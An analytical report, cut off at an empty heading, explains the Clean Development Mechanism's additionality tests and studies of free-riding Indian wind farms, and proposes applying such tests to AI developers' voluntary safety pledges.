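# Additionality tests in carbon offset markets and what they offer for judging AI restraint

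## What additionality means, and why AI pledges raise the same question

Carbon offset markets let a company or country pay for a cut in greenhouse gas emissions somewhere else and count that cut towards its own target. The unit of trade is the carbon credit, a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided or removed, with other gases counted in proportion to how strongly they warm the climate. A credit becomes an offset when the buyer sets it against its own emissions. Offsetting only makes sense if the cut would not have happened without the credits, a property called additionality, which has troubled the market almost from the start. *A Statistically-driven Approach to Offset-based GHG Additionality Determinations* (Trexler, Broekhoff and Kosloff, 2006) traces the first analysis of additionality to an agroforestry project in Guatemala, which the power company AES funded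 in 1989 only because it was worried about climate change. Additionality was easy to judge in that case, but it has been harder to judge for many later projects.

AI developers now make promises that raise a similar problem. Since 2023 they have pledged to governments to test their models for dangerous abilities, secure them against theft and report on their limits. A developer can keep such a promise without changing anything if it promised only what it was going to do anyway. People in carbon markets have tried for more than thirty years to distinguish real changes from existing plans, often with poor results, and that record is a reasonable place to look for tests.

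### How a credit works

Credits start from a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Someone later measures or calculates the project's actual emissions, and the developer receives one credit for each tonne below the baseline. A buyer uses the credits to emit that many tonnes more than its limit would otherwise allow.

In *The Additionality Double Standard*, the law professors Salzman and Weisbach (2024) illustrate this with a region whose law caps emissions at 100 tons. A company inside the cap pays a landowner outside it to cut 5 tons, and in return may emit 5 more. Emissions under the cap are now 105 tons, the landowner's are 5 lower, and the total is what the law intended. If the landowner would have made the cut anyway, nothing offsets the company's extra 5 tons, and total emissions are 5 tons higher than the law intended.

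Now suppose buyers use 100 credits, 52 of which come from free riders, developers who would have built their projects without any credit income. (The proportion comes from research on Indian wind farms, discussed below.) The buyers emit 100 tonnes more than they could have without the credits. The additional projects cut emissions by 48 tonnes, but the free riders' 52 tonnes of "reductions" would have happened anyway, so they offset nothing. Global emissions therefore end up 52 tonnes higher than if the credits had never existed. A bad offset is worse than a wasted subsidy because it also lets the buyer emit more.

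### Free riders and inflated baselines

A credit can fail to represent a real cut in emissions for two reasons, which studies of the market often count together. The project may not be additional, or it may be additional but receive more credits than the tonnes of emissions it cut, which is called over-crediting.

A little algebra keeps them apart. Call the baseline B, the project's actual emissions A, and the counterfactual C, which is what emissions would truly have been without the credits. The developer receives B − A credits. The real cut is C − A. The difference between the two, B − C, is the number of credits with no cut behind them. Here are three invented projects, each with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes and actual emissions of 900:

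| Project | Counterfactual (C) | Credits (B − A) | Real cut (C − A) | Empty credits (B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional, correctly credited | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Additional, over-credited | 940 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Not additional | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The non-additional project earns its credits because its business-as-usual emissions, those it would have produced under existing plans and prices, were already below the baseline. *Super-Additionality*, an economics discussion paper, describes the owner of such an offset as claiming credits up to the baseline without reducing anything. The three projects look identical to a regulator, who can see A and B but not C, because C never happened.

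*How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a report to the European Commission, is the best-known review of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol scheme that credited projects in developing countries. It concluded that 85 percent of the projects it covered had a low likelihood of both being additional and not over-estimating their savings. Only 2 percent had a high likelihood. A project could fail on either ground, so the 85 percent can include projects that were additional but received too many credits. For example, a family might buy an efficient cooking stove only because of credit money, but the project could still claim more savings than the stove delivers. The report judged that stove projects probably overstated their savings considerably because of unrealistic assumptions. A later analysis, cited in the review *Are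 Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), put the over-crediting at more than ninefold, or over nine credits for each tonne saved.

### Who does the judging

Project developers write the case for their own projects' additionality. The CDM's Executive Board, set up under the UN climate convention, accredited private firms called validators to check that case before the Board registered a project. A second accredited firm later verified the emissions cuts. Romm and colleagues describe this as the most rigorous oversight of any offset scheme of its time.

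In the voluntary market, which is outside the treaty system, companies buy credits to meet targets they have set for themselves. Private registries write the rules and issue the credits. The largest is Verra, whose Verified Carbon Standard accounts for 64 percent of the registered offsets that Salzman and Weisbach counted. The other main registries are Gold Standard, the American Carbon Registry and the Climate Action Reserve. Of the roughly 5.2 billion credits that Romm and colleagues tally, the CDM issued 2.4 billion and these four registries issued 1.9 billion. The rest came from Joint Implementation, a sister scheme of the CDM for countries with their own Kyoto targets.

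Almost everyone in this chain benefits when more credits are issued. Developers generally hire and pay the firms that check them, and registries earn fees on each credit they issue. Buyers can also gain from credits that aren't additional. A project that would have gone ahead anyway has no extra costs to recover, so it can sell its credits cheaply, and a cheap credit covers a tonne of emissions as well as an expensive one. Salzman and Weisbach conclude that neither side of the sale has any incentive to make sure the offset is additional.

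Joint Implementation offers some evidence that how auditors are paid matters. Host countries chose and paid the auditing firms. In a random sample cited by Romm and colleagues, 77 percent of the projects approved by the firm with the largest market share rested on implausible additionality claims. Among projects approved by other auditors, 12 percent had implausible claims and another 46 percent had questionable ones. The leading firm's market share grew over time, though these figures don't prove that leniency won it business.

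### Why a stricter test is not simply a better one

Trexler and colleagues describe additionality as a thought experiment in which you hold everything else constant, take away the credits, and ask whether the project still happens. Nobody can run this experiment, and even the developer may not know the answer. According to the Offset Guide, a reference site for credit buyers, every developer also has an incentive to argue that credits were decisive, whether or not they were.

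Regulators therefore rely on questions they can answer: whether the law already requires the project, whether it would pay for itself, and whether similar firms already do the same thing. The CDM combined several of these in a standard procedure. Any such test will pass some free riders (false positives) and fail some additional projects (false negatives). Trexler and colleagues call the results "phantom reductions" and "lost opportunities".

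A profit-based test treats a project as additional if its expected return without credits falls below a set hurdle. Free riders tend to have higher returns than additional projects, but the two groups overlap. Some free riders look unprofitable on paper, and some projects with decent returns would still have stalled without credits because of obstacles other than money. Suppose 1,000 projects apply, offering one tonne each, and 800 are free riders. With the hurdle at 10 percent, 180 of the 200 additional projects pass, along with 240 free riders. If the regulator lowers the hurdle to 8 percent, only 120 additional projects and 80 free riders pass. Phantom reductions fall from 240 tonnes to 80, but lost opportunities rise from 20 tonnes to 80. Moving the hurdle reduces one error only by increasing the other, so the regulator needs better evidence about each project to reduce both.

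Even after the tightening, 40 percent of the credits in this example represent no additional reductions, because so many of the applicants were free riders. Trexler and colleagues made the same point about the 2006 market, estimating that 5 billion tonnes a year of non-additional reductions could be offered for credit against demand of about 700 million. A test that wrongly passed a tenth of these would have let in 500 million tonnes, enough to meet most of the demand without any additional reductions.

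How strict to be is then a policy question, and the two errors do different damage. The Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?* explains that only false positives undermine the credits' environmental integrity. False negatives leave worthwhile emission cuts unmade and raise the cost of meeting a target, which Trexler and colleagues thought would matter more as demand grew.

### From emission cuts to promises

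Salzman and Weisbach point out that the same problem appears outside carbon markets, wherever a government pays people to do something. An American tax credit has helped finance about 3 million homes for low-income tenants since 1986. Developers would surely have built some of them without it, yet no rule makes a developer prove that its building was additional. The reward does not have to be money. A company that calls itself "net zero" because of its offsets can gain customers, investors and staff.

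An AI developer that signs a safety pledge may earn this sort of goodwill, and perhaps some patience from legislators, although nobody can trade its pledge as a credit. In return, the developer offers restraint, which means withholding, delaying, weakening, testing or securing a system at some disadvantage to itself. Suppose a developer promises to let outside experts attack its next model before release, and does so. If it had already signed contracts with those experts when it made the promise, the promise added nothing to what it planned to do. Likewise, a government adds nothing by renouncing a weapon its armed forces never wanted.

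Scholars of international treaties faced this problem in the 1990s. Some had found that states mostly comply with their agreements, with little threat of punishment, and that lapses come mainly from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. They concluded that future agreements could rely on persuasion and technical help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected this conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties required little of them.

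Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at thirty concerts, half of them in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra short of practice can switch to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, so she learns very little from her count unless she allows for difficulty.

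For a treaty, the equivalent of difficulty is depth, which is how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is the same idea as additionality. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough ways to estimate what states would have done, which are to take the state of affairs at the time of signing or to project the trend of the preceding years. The choice of baseline can determine whether a commitment counts as additional. If a developer has been doubling its safety testing every year and pledges to double it again, the pledge looks substantial compared with last year's level, but it only continues the trend.

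They also explain why shallow agreements need so little enforcement. In their model, two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. As an agreement cuts tariffs further, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating takes a heavier punishment. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

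The historical cases mostly fit the theory. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before its ratification. The treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well. START, for example, cut strategic warheads by 40 percent without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these cuts look deep, but add that the baseline comes from the behaviour of a Soviet Union that soon ceased to exist. That is a fair point, though it also shows how easily a disputed counterfactual can be used to defend a theory against a case that doesn't fit.

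Broken promises need to be interpreted as carefully as kept ones. According to Downs and colleagues, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was both the most ambitious arms agreement of its kind and the most violated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. This is bad news about compliance, but it also hints that the original commitments had some depth, since a company has little reason to retreat from a promise that doesn't burden it. The evidence is weak, because a measure that a company planned for its own reasons can become burdensome later.

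### Whether anyone has tested AI pledges for additionality

Several writers have come close to testing AI pledges for additionality. When seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, the education company DeepLearning.AI remarked in a news item, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, that the companies might already be following most of them. The law firm Slaughter and May made a similar comment about the promised testing in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. After the 2024 Seoul summit produced another set of commitments, the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* noted, paragraph by paragraph, which companies were already complying, though its author was working from memory. These were quick checks of the pledges against what companies were already doing when they signed, which is the simpler of the two estimates that Downs and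 colleagues proposed.

The most thorough study of AI pledges measures compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. A company earned a point for documenting a practice, whether or not the pledge had prompted it. The automated part of the search looked for actions from the start of 2023, about half a year before the first companies signed. Wang and colleagues do not try to estimate how much the commitments changed what companies did, but they recommend that signatories publish reports that would, among other things, clarify whether the companies acted differently than they might have without the commitments.

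Others have borrowed different parts of the carbon market. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), for example, proposes a trading system to reward efficient AI models, using the market's incentives but not its tests. No published study appears to have applied an additionality test to an AI pledge, so the attempt in this report is new analysis without an established literature to support it.

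## The Clean Development Mechanism's additionality tool

The CDM's standard procedure is the obvious additionality test to borrow because it is detailed enough to copy. The CDM's Executive Board adopted the first version in October 2004. The seventh, the *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), dates from 23 November 2012. A developer goes through up to five steps and writes the answers into a project file, which a validator checks. A project that is the first of its kind passes at once. Any other project must have a lawful alternative, must look either unprofitable or blocked by some barrier, and must not be common practice.

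### First of its kind, and lawful alternatives

Step 0 is optional. A project passes it and skips the remaining steps if no other plant in the area, normally the whole country, makes the same product with the same technology. In return, the developer accepts a crediting period of at most ten years, with no renewal. This is presumably because people seldom build the first plant of its kind as a matter of routine. But Cames and colleagues note that a country's first aluminium plant would always pass, even if its technology was clearly business as usual.

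Before the Board wrote detailed rules for this step in 2011, developers could also define their technology very narrowly. For the conservation group WWF, Schneider reviewed the files of 93 randomly chosen registered projects in *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?* (2007). In 14 percent, the developer claimed that the project was the first of its kind, sometimes when many similar plants already existed. The Board later asked its methodology experts to explore a market-share threshold, such as 2.5 percent, according to UNFCCC's *Definitions of market penetration metrics and thresholds for additionality demonstration* (2022).

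In Step 1 the developer lists the realistic ways of supplying the same output. The list has to include the project itself without credits and, where it applies, continuing as before. Other options depend on the investor. A coal plant may be a realistic alternative for a public utility but not for an independent company that builds wind farms. The developer then removes any option that would break the law, unless it can show that the authorities systematically fail to enforce that law. If only the project remains, the project fails the test because the law already requires it. Subsidies and other national policies complicate this step, as discussed below.

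Developers often did this step badly. Only 57 percent of the projects in Schneider's sample listed alternatives systematically. In November 2010 the environmental news site Dialogue Earth published an analysis of 143 Chinese wind projects. Almost none had compared wind with coal, although coal supplied 80 percent of the market. Chinese policy restricted building coal plants smaller than 135 megawatts, so a coal plant the size of a typical wind farm was not a lawful alternative.

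### The investment test on one wind farm

Step 2 tests whether the project would be worth building without credits. If credits are its only income, as when a landfill operator burns off methane, the developer needs only a simple cost analysis showing that at least one alternative costs less. If the project has other income, the developer can compare the project's return with the returns on the alternatives. Far more often, developers use a benchmark analysis, which compares the project's internal rate of return (IRR) with the return investors normally require. The IRR is the yearly return at which a project's discounted income equals its discounted cost.

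Here is an invented wind farm of 50 megawatts, which costs €60 million to build and runs for 20 years. It sells 110,000 megawatt-hours a year at €60 each, for an income of €6.6 million, and spends €1.2 million a year on running costs. That leaves €5.4 million a year. (Assume that all figures are after tax and inflation and that the farm is worth nothing at the end.) The IRR is the value of r that solves this equation, in millions of euros:

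60 = 5.4/(1 + r) + 5.4/(1 + r)² + … + 5.4/(1 + r)²⁰

Without credits, the wind farm's IRR is 6.4 percent. The usual benchmark for Chinese wind farms is 8 percent, so the farm looks like a poor investment and passes the test. Suppose it displaces 100,000 tonnes of emissions from coal power each year and can sell a credit for each tonne at €10 throughout its life. Its yearly income then rises to €6.4 million and its IRR to 8.6 percent. By the logic of the test, the credits have turned a project that investors would refuse into one they would accept.

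The developer must also do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the main assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. In UNFCCC's *Investment analysis*, the detailed rules for this step as they stood in 2022, the normal range is at least 10 percent up and down. It applies to anything that makes up more than a fifth of total costs or revenues. For the invented farm, the results are:

| Case | Building cost | Yearly income after running costs | IRR |
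|---|---|---|---|
| No credits | €60m | €5.40m | 6.4% |
| Credits at €10 | €60m | €6.40m | 8.6% |
| No credits, electricity price 10% higher | €60m | €6.06m | 7.9% |
| No credits, building cost 10% lower | €54m | €5.40m | 7.8% |
| No credits, both changes together | €54m | €6.06m | 9.3% |

Either change alone leaves the farm just below 8 percent, so it still passes. If both happen, it earns more without credits than it was supposed to earn with them. The rules don't require developers to test such combinations. Validators should consider how the variables move together, but only once some scenario has crossed the benchmark. In a random sample of 30 projects, Cames and colleagues found no developer that had varied two key inputs at once. Nearly all the developers dismissed even a 10 percent change in a single input as implausible.

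### Choosing the benchmark

A higher benchmark makes it easier for a project to look unprofitable. Version 7 lets developers base the benchmark on government bond rates plus a premium for risk, on the returns that lenders and investors expect from comparable projects, or on an official figure used for real investment decisions. A company may use its own required return only if no other company could build the project, because one investor's refusal proves little if another would have gone ahead. The company must also have applied the same figure to similar projects before.

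Early developers often ignored this restriction. In Schneider's sample, 58 percent of the projects with a benchmark analysis took the benchmark from internal company information. Required returns in the sample ranged from 4 to 22 percent and sometimes differed between projects of the same type in the same country.

China had the opposite problem, because Cames and colleagues found that 99 percent of its wind projects used the same official benchmark of 8 percent. The figure came from interim government rules of 2002 for assessing retrofits of electrical equipment, and they found no reason to think it matched what investors in wind farms actually demanded. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2010) objected to a wind farm in Inner Mongolia partly because its developer still relied on this benchmark.

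Developers can instead calculate a market benchmark, the weighted average cost of capital (WACC):

WACC = (cost of equity × equity share) + (cost of debt × debt share × (1 − tax rate))

The 2022 rules set a default cost of equity of 7.69 percent for Chinese energy projects and a default financing mix of half equity and half debt. With a hypothetical lending rate of 5 percent and a tax rate of 25 percent, the WACC is 5.7 percent. The wind farm above, with its IRR still at 6.4 percent, would exceed that benchmark, so it would count as profitable and fail the test.

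### Whether the credits made a difference

The official test doesn't require credits to lift a project's return above the benchmark, as they do in the wind farm example, where the benchmark is 8 percent. Developers and regulators argued over whether a project had to become attractive with credits, and in 2005 the Board ruled that it only had to be unattractive without them. The early tool also had a final step on the impact of CDM registration, which UNFCCC's *Draft revised tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* struck out in 2007.

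The ruling allowed some strange cases. Schneider describes a 125-megawatt wind project in the Indian state of Karnataka with an IRR of 7.36 percent without credits and 7.87 percent with them. Its developer said the project required a return of 10.75 percent. Since the project fell short of that even with credits, either something else explains why anyone built it, or the developer's figure was wrong and the project may never have needed credits.

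*Investment Additionality in the CDM* covers 222 registered projects. Credits raised the IRR by less than two percentage points in 26 percent of them. Wind and hydropower gained much less than landfill gas and biogas. Schneider found effects from half a point for a wind farm to 29 points for a project that captured coal mine methane. Partly from such differences between project types, he estimated that additionality was unlikely or questionable for roughly 40 percent of registered projects, which were expected to earn about 20 percent of the credits. He also cites a survey of people in and around the market, including developers and validators, in which 86 percent agreed that credit income was in many cases "the icing on the cake" and did not decide the investment.

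### Returns that land just above 8 percent

Developers did not have to show that credits would lift a project's return over its benchmark, but most reported the return with credits anyway. To look for manipulation, Cames and colleagues compared the reported returns of all the Chinese wind projects that used the common 8 percent benchmark. Most had an IRR of 6 to 7 percent without credits and 8 to 10 percent with them. With credits, very few projects were just below 8 percent, while many were at 8 percent or barely above.

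This may have an innocent explanation, since projects that couldn't reach 8 percent even with credits would be missing from the data if they never went ahead or their developers never applied. To check, Cames and colleagues recalculated the returns with a credit price of €10, the median across all registered projects. Many farms then fell short of 8 percent. About 70 projects with returns of 4 to 6 percent before credits had assumed prices as high as €17. Cames and colleagues describe these as about 1 percent of Chinese wind projects, but their chart covers at most 1,200 projects, so the share must be closer to 6 percent.

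The invented farm shows why a developer might do this. On a less windy site, it would earn €4.8 million a year instead of €5.4 million, and its IRR would be 5.0 percent. Selling credits would raise the IRR to only 7.3 percent at a price of €10, but to 8.8 percent at €17.

The same pattern appeared among the Vietnamese hydropower projects that Cames and colleagues examined. More than half would have missed their benchmarks at €10 a credit. Their developers had assumed a median price of €15.50, and in some cases as much as €30, while the median among the remaining projects was €10. Developers as a whole did not exaggerate, however, since their median assumption stayed close to market prices until 2010 and to analysts' forecasts after that. The very high assumptions may have come mainly from projects that needed them to reach their benchmarks.

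This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns the credit price, which did not decide whether a project passed. Overstating that price makes a project's return with credits look better but doesn't change its return without them. To cheat on the official test, a developer would have to understate the project's profits without credits, and there is some evidence that developers did this. Schneider cites a finding that developers of Indian wind farms appeared to leave out tax benefits systematically, which made their returns look much lower. Cames and colleagues report that some developers gave banks different figures from the ones in their CDM files. Developers want a project to look sound to a lender and unviable to the Board, so at least one of the two sets of figures is likely to be slanted.

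Even an honest developer would struggle to say whether a wind farm needed the credits. In the invented case, credits add 2.2 percentage points to the return, and a 10 percent rise in the electricity price adds 1.5. Cames and colleagues call this a problem of signal and noise, because the effect of credits is too small, compared with ordinary uncertainty about the other inputs, to show that they were decisive. Governments and state companies also build power plants for reasons such as energy security, so they might have built a plant with a low return even without credits.

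The files did improve. Cames and colleagues repeated part of Schneider's review on 29 projects, most registered after 2007. More than 80 percent of the files contained detailed data on costs and revenues, compared with fewer than half in the earlier sample. None gave only the final result, as 10 percent had in the earlier sample. In more than 80 percent of the validation reports, validators confirmed that they had checked at least some of the key assumptions, often against contracts. The 2022 rules require working spreadsheets with readable formulas, and every input must have been valid when the developer decided to invest.

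These changes let an outsider repeat the calculation and catch plain errors. They help less with inputs that require judgment, such as future fuel or credit prices, because the developer still knows far more about the project than the validator does. Unlike the voluntary registries Verra and the Climate Action Reserve, the CDM did not require developers to declare that their information was true. Cames and colleagues recommended adding such a declaration so that a false statement might have consequences under national law.

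### Barrier analysis

Instead of using the investment test, a developer can argue in Step 3 that the project faces a barrier other than low profit, such as a lack of trained staff, unproven technology, or banks that won't lend in the country. The barrier must be enough to stop the project but not every alternative, and the CDM must help to overcome it.

Barrier analysis was the most popular route in the early years, and Schneider found it in 74 percent of his sample. Many of the barriers were risks that almost any investor faces, such as changes in exchange rates. One developer of a plant that burned rice husks cited the risk of storing the husks. Others said their own management was unwilling to invest. One said its main barrier was that the "project would not occur without CERs" (certified emission reductions, the CDM's credits), which is what it was supposed to prove. In 43 percent of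 the cases the developer offered no evidence for its key barriers, and only 6 percent of the validators' reports assessed each barrier in detail.

Industry representatives complained that this rewarded good storytellers. Schneider cites a study that classed two Indian projects as clearly non-additional. The Board registered one and rejected the other, whose developer had described the project as attractive without the CDM.

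In late 2009 the Board issued guidelines requiring developers to count any barrier that money could remove as a cost in the investment analysis. If a wind farm faces sandstorms, for example, the developer can add the price of repairs or insurance and recalculate the IRR. The guidelines sharply reduced the share of projects that relied on barriers without an investment analysis. Cames and colleagues put it at about 24 percent for projects registered before 2010 and 1 to 2 percent for later ones. They recommended removing the barrier step, while accepting that some profitable projects stall for reasons that are hard to price.

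### Common practice

A project that passes either test goes on to Step 4, which checks whether the developer's claim to need credits is credible. The claim is hard to believe if similar companies keep building the same thing without them. Small projects are exempt from this step.

The early versions had no threshold. Since 2011 there has been a numerical rule for most types of project, including renewable power. The developer counts the existing plants in the country with the same kind of output and a capacity within 50 percent of its own, leaving out those in the CDM. (Since 2012 it has also left out plants that are still applying.) Call the total N, and the number that use a similar technology S. The project is common practice, and fails, if both of these are true:

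S/N > 20 percent, and S > 3

For the 50-megawatt wind farm, the relevant plants are those between 25 and 75 megawatts. Suppose there are 40 of them. If 6 are wind farms, the share is 15 percent and the project passes. If 10 are wind farms, the share is 25 percent and it fails. But suppose 7 of those 10 had registered with the CDM. They drop out of the count, leaving 3 wind farms among 33 plants, or 9 percent, and the project passes even though the country still has the same number of wind farms.

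If CDM projects are left out of the comparison and every new wind farm registers, wind power can never become common practice, however profitable it is. The exclusion is meant to remove plants that needed credits, since they don't show what happens without them. Cames and colleagues examined 30 projects and found only three whose developers had identified similar plants outside the CDM. Nine developers argued that their plants must need credits because all the comparable plants were using or seeking them, an argument that assumes the earlier projects were additional.

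Developers also had a lot of freedom in choosing what to count. In 24 of the 30 projects, they looked only at a province or another area smaller than the country, usually arguing that investment conditions differed from place to place. All 11 Chinese wind projects in the sample did this, although China had set national support prices for wind power in 2009, in four bands based on how windy a region was. A developer could also call another plant "different" because its costs per unit were at least 20 percent higher or lower. The size range can mislead as well, since a 20-megawatt wind farm would not count as similar to the 50-megawatt one even if both used identical turbines.

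The 20 percent threshold suits some industries better than others. Where companies can choose between only two technologies, both may exceed it, while in a power sector with many, perhaps none will. Cames and colleagues add that if a country has only four plants and three use the same technology, a fifth plant of that type still passes, because a technology counts as common practice only if more than three plants use it. The test also counts everything ever built, so wind power could make up a large share of a country's new plants for years before it reached 20 percent of the total. They suggest looking at recent construction as well, and treating a project as common practice if it fails on either measure.

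Even so, Schneider and Cames et al. both thought this kind of test more objective than the others because it does not depend on the developer's motives. Schneider gives the example of a company with poor credit that can build a gas power plant only with help from the CDM. The plant may well pass the investment test. But if gas plants are profitable in that country, another company would probably have built one nearby, and emissions would have been much the same. Counting similar plants can reveal this, and outsiders can check the industry-wide facts it relies on. When the UNFCCC drafted rules for the Article 6.4 mechanism, the CDM's successor under the Paris Agreement, it kept the common-practice test and set out to strengthen it.

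### Prior consideration

A project could pass all these steps even if its developer had never heard of the CDM when construction began and so could not have been influenced by credits. The CDM therefore also has a prior consideration rule, which requires the developer to have been counting on credits before committing to the project. This rule was part of the tool until 2007, when the Board moved it into the general instructions for project files.

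At first, developers relied on their own documents to prove prior consideration. About a third of the projects in Schneider's sample sought credits for a period before validation or registration, so they had to give evidence that the CDM had played a serious part in the decision to go ahead. Only 55 percent of these projects gave any information about this, and about two thirds of those backed it with evidence. The Board had registered all of these projects, although only 36 percent met the requirement. Schneider also mentions reports that some developers had backdated their documents.

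In August 2008 the Board changed the kind of evidence it would accept. According to UNFCCC's *Guidelines on the demonstration and assessment of prior consideration of the CDM*, a developer whose project starts on or after 2 August 2008 has to notify the secretariat and the host government within six months. The developer fills in a standard form with the project's location and a short description, and the secretariat puts the notice on a public list. A developer that has already published its project file doesn't need to send one. Later rules set the deadline at 180 days. If a developer misses it, UNFCCC's *Implementation of the prior consideration of the CDM requirement* requires the validator to conclude that the developer did not seriously consider the CDM.

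Older projects still had to rely on documents such as board minutes, contracts with CDM consultants or draft agreements to sell credits. The validator had to check that these were authentic and showed continuing work towards registration. A gap of less than two years between documents was acceptable, a gap of more than three years meant failure, and the validator decided cases in between.

Cames and colleagues considered the notice a clear improvement, since nobody can backdate an entry on a list that someone else keeps. But it can only rule projects out. A developer who files no notice probably wasn't relying on credits. Filing one shows only that the developer knew about the credits and wanted them, and a company that would have built its wind farm anyway has every reason to file, since the form takes little effort. Cames and colleagues also thought 180 days too generous, because construction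 may be well advanced by then, and proposed 30 days. A shorter deadline would exclude more developers who learned about the credits late, but not those who knew about them from the start and didn't need them.

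## Indian wind farms: checking the investment test against what was built

The investment test relies on a developer's own forecast of what a wind farm will earn. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the wind farms that developers in India built with and without credits. If someone built a small wind farm on a poor site without credits, a larger farm on a better site nearby probably didn't need them either. The paper estimates that at least 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind farms went to projects that would very likely have been built anyway.

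### The farms and the setting

Calel and colleagues took a list of Indian wind farms from the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance, traced each farm to its village, and matched the list to CDM applications. Of the 1,346 farms, built between 1992 and 2013, 476 had registered for credits and 870 had not. The researchers estimated each site's wind speeds from hourly weather data and its distance to the grid from the coordinates of electrical substations.

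India looked like a good place for the CDM to make a difference. It had very little wind power at the turn of the century, and most observers blamed the high cost of building it. In *Potential of wind power projects under the Clean Development Mechanism in India* (2007), Purohit and Michaelowa estimated that India had developed less than 15 percent of its potential and that the CDM could speed up development. Capacity grew more than twentyfold, and CDM-registered farms made up nearly half of what developers added between 2000 and 2013. Calel and colleagues chose India because earlier researchers had tended to look for non-additional projects where such projects were most likely to be found.

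But Purohit and Michaelowa had also seen reasons for doubt, since capital for wind power was abundant in India and the tax breaks were generous. By their account, the 125-megawatt Karnataka project from Schneider's review would have returned 11 percent without credits at the industry's average building costs, and 22 percent with the tax breaks. Its developer reported 7 percent, and the Board registered the project.

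### Ranking farms without calculating their profits

Calel and colleagues compared only farms built in the same state and year, which faced the same taxes and, under state-wide tariffs, earned the same price for their electricity. They assumed that the remaining differences in profit came mostly from three things they could measure:

- **Size.** A larger farm spreads its fixed planning costs over more turbines.
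- **Wind.** A windier site produces more electricity from the same turbine. They used one common turbine model for every site, so that a developer who had picked a poor turbine would not seem to need credits more.
- **Distance to the grid.** A closer site needs less cable and loses less power on the way.

They then took each farm with credits and looked for a farm without credits that was no larger, no windier and no closer to the grid. If they found one, they classed the farm with credits as a "blatantly inframarginal project", which is an economist's way of saying an obvious free rider. Here are three invented farms from the same state and year:

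| Farm | Credits | Size | Average output, as a share of maximum | Distance to grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 10 MW | 16% | 12 km |
| B | Yes | 40 MW | 18% | 6 km |
| C | Yes | 50 MW | 14% | 4 km |

Farm B is better than farm A in every respect, so it is an obvious free rider. Farm C is larger than A and closer to the grid, but its site is less windy. C may well be more profitable than A, but showing this would require working out how much size is worth compared with wind. The method avoids that calculation, so it leaves C unclassified and gives only a partial ranking.

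Let V be a farm's expected profit without credits, and R the lowest profit at which developers will build. Someone built A without credits, so V(A) ≥ R. B is at least as attractive as A, so V(B) ≥ V(A). Therefore V(B) ≥ R, and B would have gone ahead without credits. This argument doesn't require knowing the actual value of V or R, which developers and validators argued about in the investment test.

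Two wind farms in the state of Gujarat provide a real example from 2011. A 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi received credits. Ten miles away at Surajbari, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without them, although the site was 3 miles farther from the nearest substation and would produce about 5 percent less power per megawatt.

### How many farms were obvious free riders

Calel and colleagues found that 257 of the 476 registered farms, or 54 percent, were obvious free riders. These farms received about 27 million of an estimated 53 million credits. The UN database had no credit totals for about half the farms, mostly small ones, so Calel and colleagues estimated those totals from the farms' size. Counting them as zero instead gives 21 million of 41 million credits, nearly the same share.

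The 52 percent is a lower bound because the method can't detect a free rider like farm C, which has no suitable farm to compare it with. Gaps in the list of farms also tend to lower the count, since a missing farm might have exposed others as free riders. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) left the Indian result out of its calculations because that result identifies only the most obvious cases and gives no central estimate for all the farms.

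Two groups of applicants help show how well the method works. Developers of 124 farms applied for credits, failed to get them, and built the farms anyway. All 124 were therefore non-additional, but the method would have flagged only 43 percent of them if they had received credits. For about 200 successful applications, Calel and colleagues could find no wind farm, though some may have been built in a form too different from the application to recognise. If the developers gave up because the projects were unprofitable even with credits, few of the projects should look like obvious free riders, and only 6.8 percent do. So the method seems to miss many free riders but wrongly flag few projects.

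Calel and colleagues also compared the CDM with a lottery. They simulated 100,000 random draws, each registering as many farms per year as the CDM did. Obvious free riders received fewer credits than under the CDM in 99.6 percent of the draws, but fewer of them were registered in only about two-thirds of the draws. The CDM's mistakes were concentrated among large farms, which earn the most credits.

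They suggest that this began with the Indian government, which had to approve each application first. It wanted projects that would contribute to the country's development, and a large farm on a windy site contributes more than a small one on a poor site. The government also didn't check additionality. According to an American diplomatic cable they quote, the head of the Indian authority's secretariat said publicly that it took the developer "at his word". The validators then passed nearly everything, and the London School of Economics (LSE) reported that the Board approved 98 percent of 666 applications for Indian wind farms. In its busiest year, the Board had to decide almost 15 cases from around the world every working day.

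### How much depends on size

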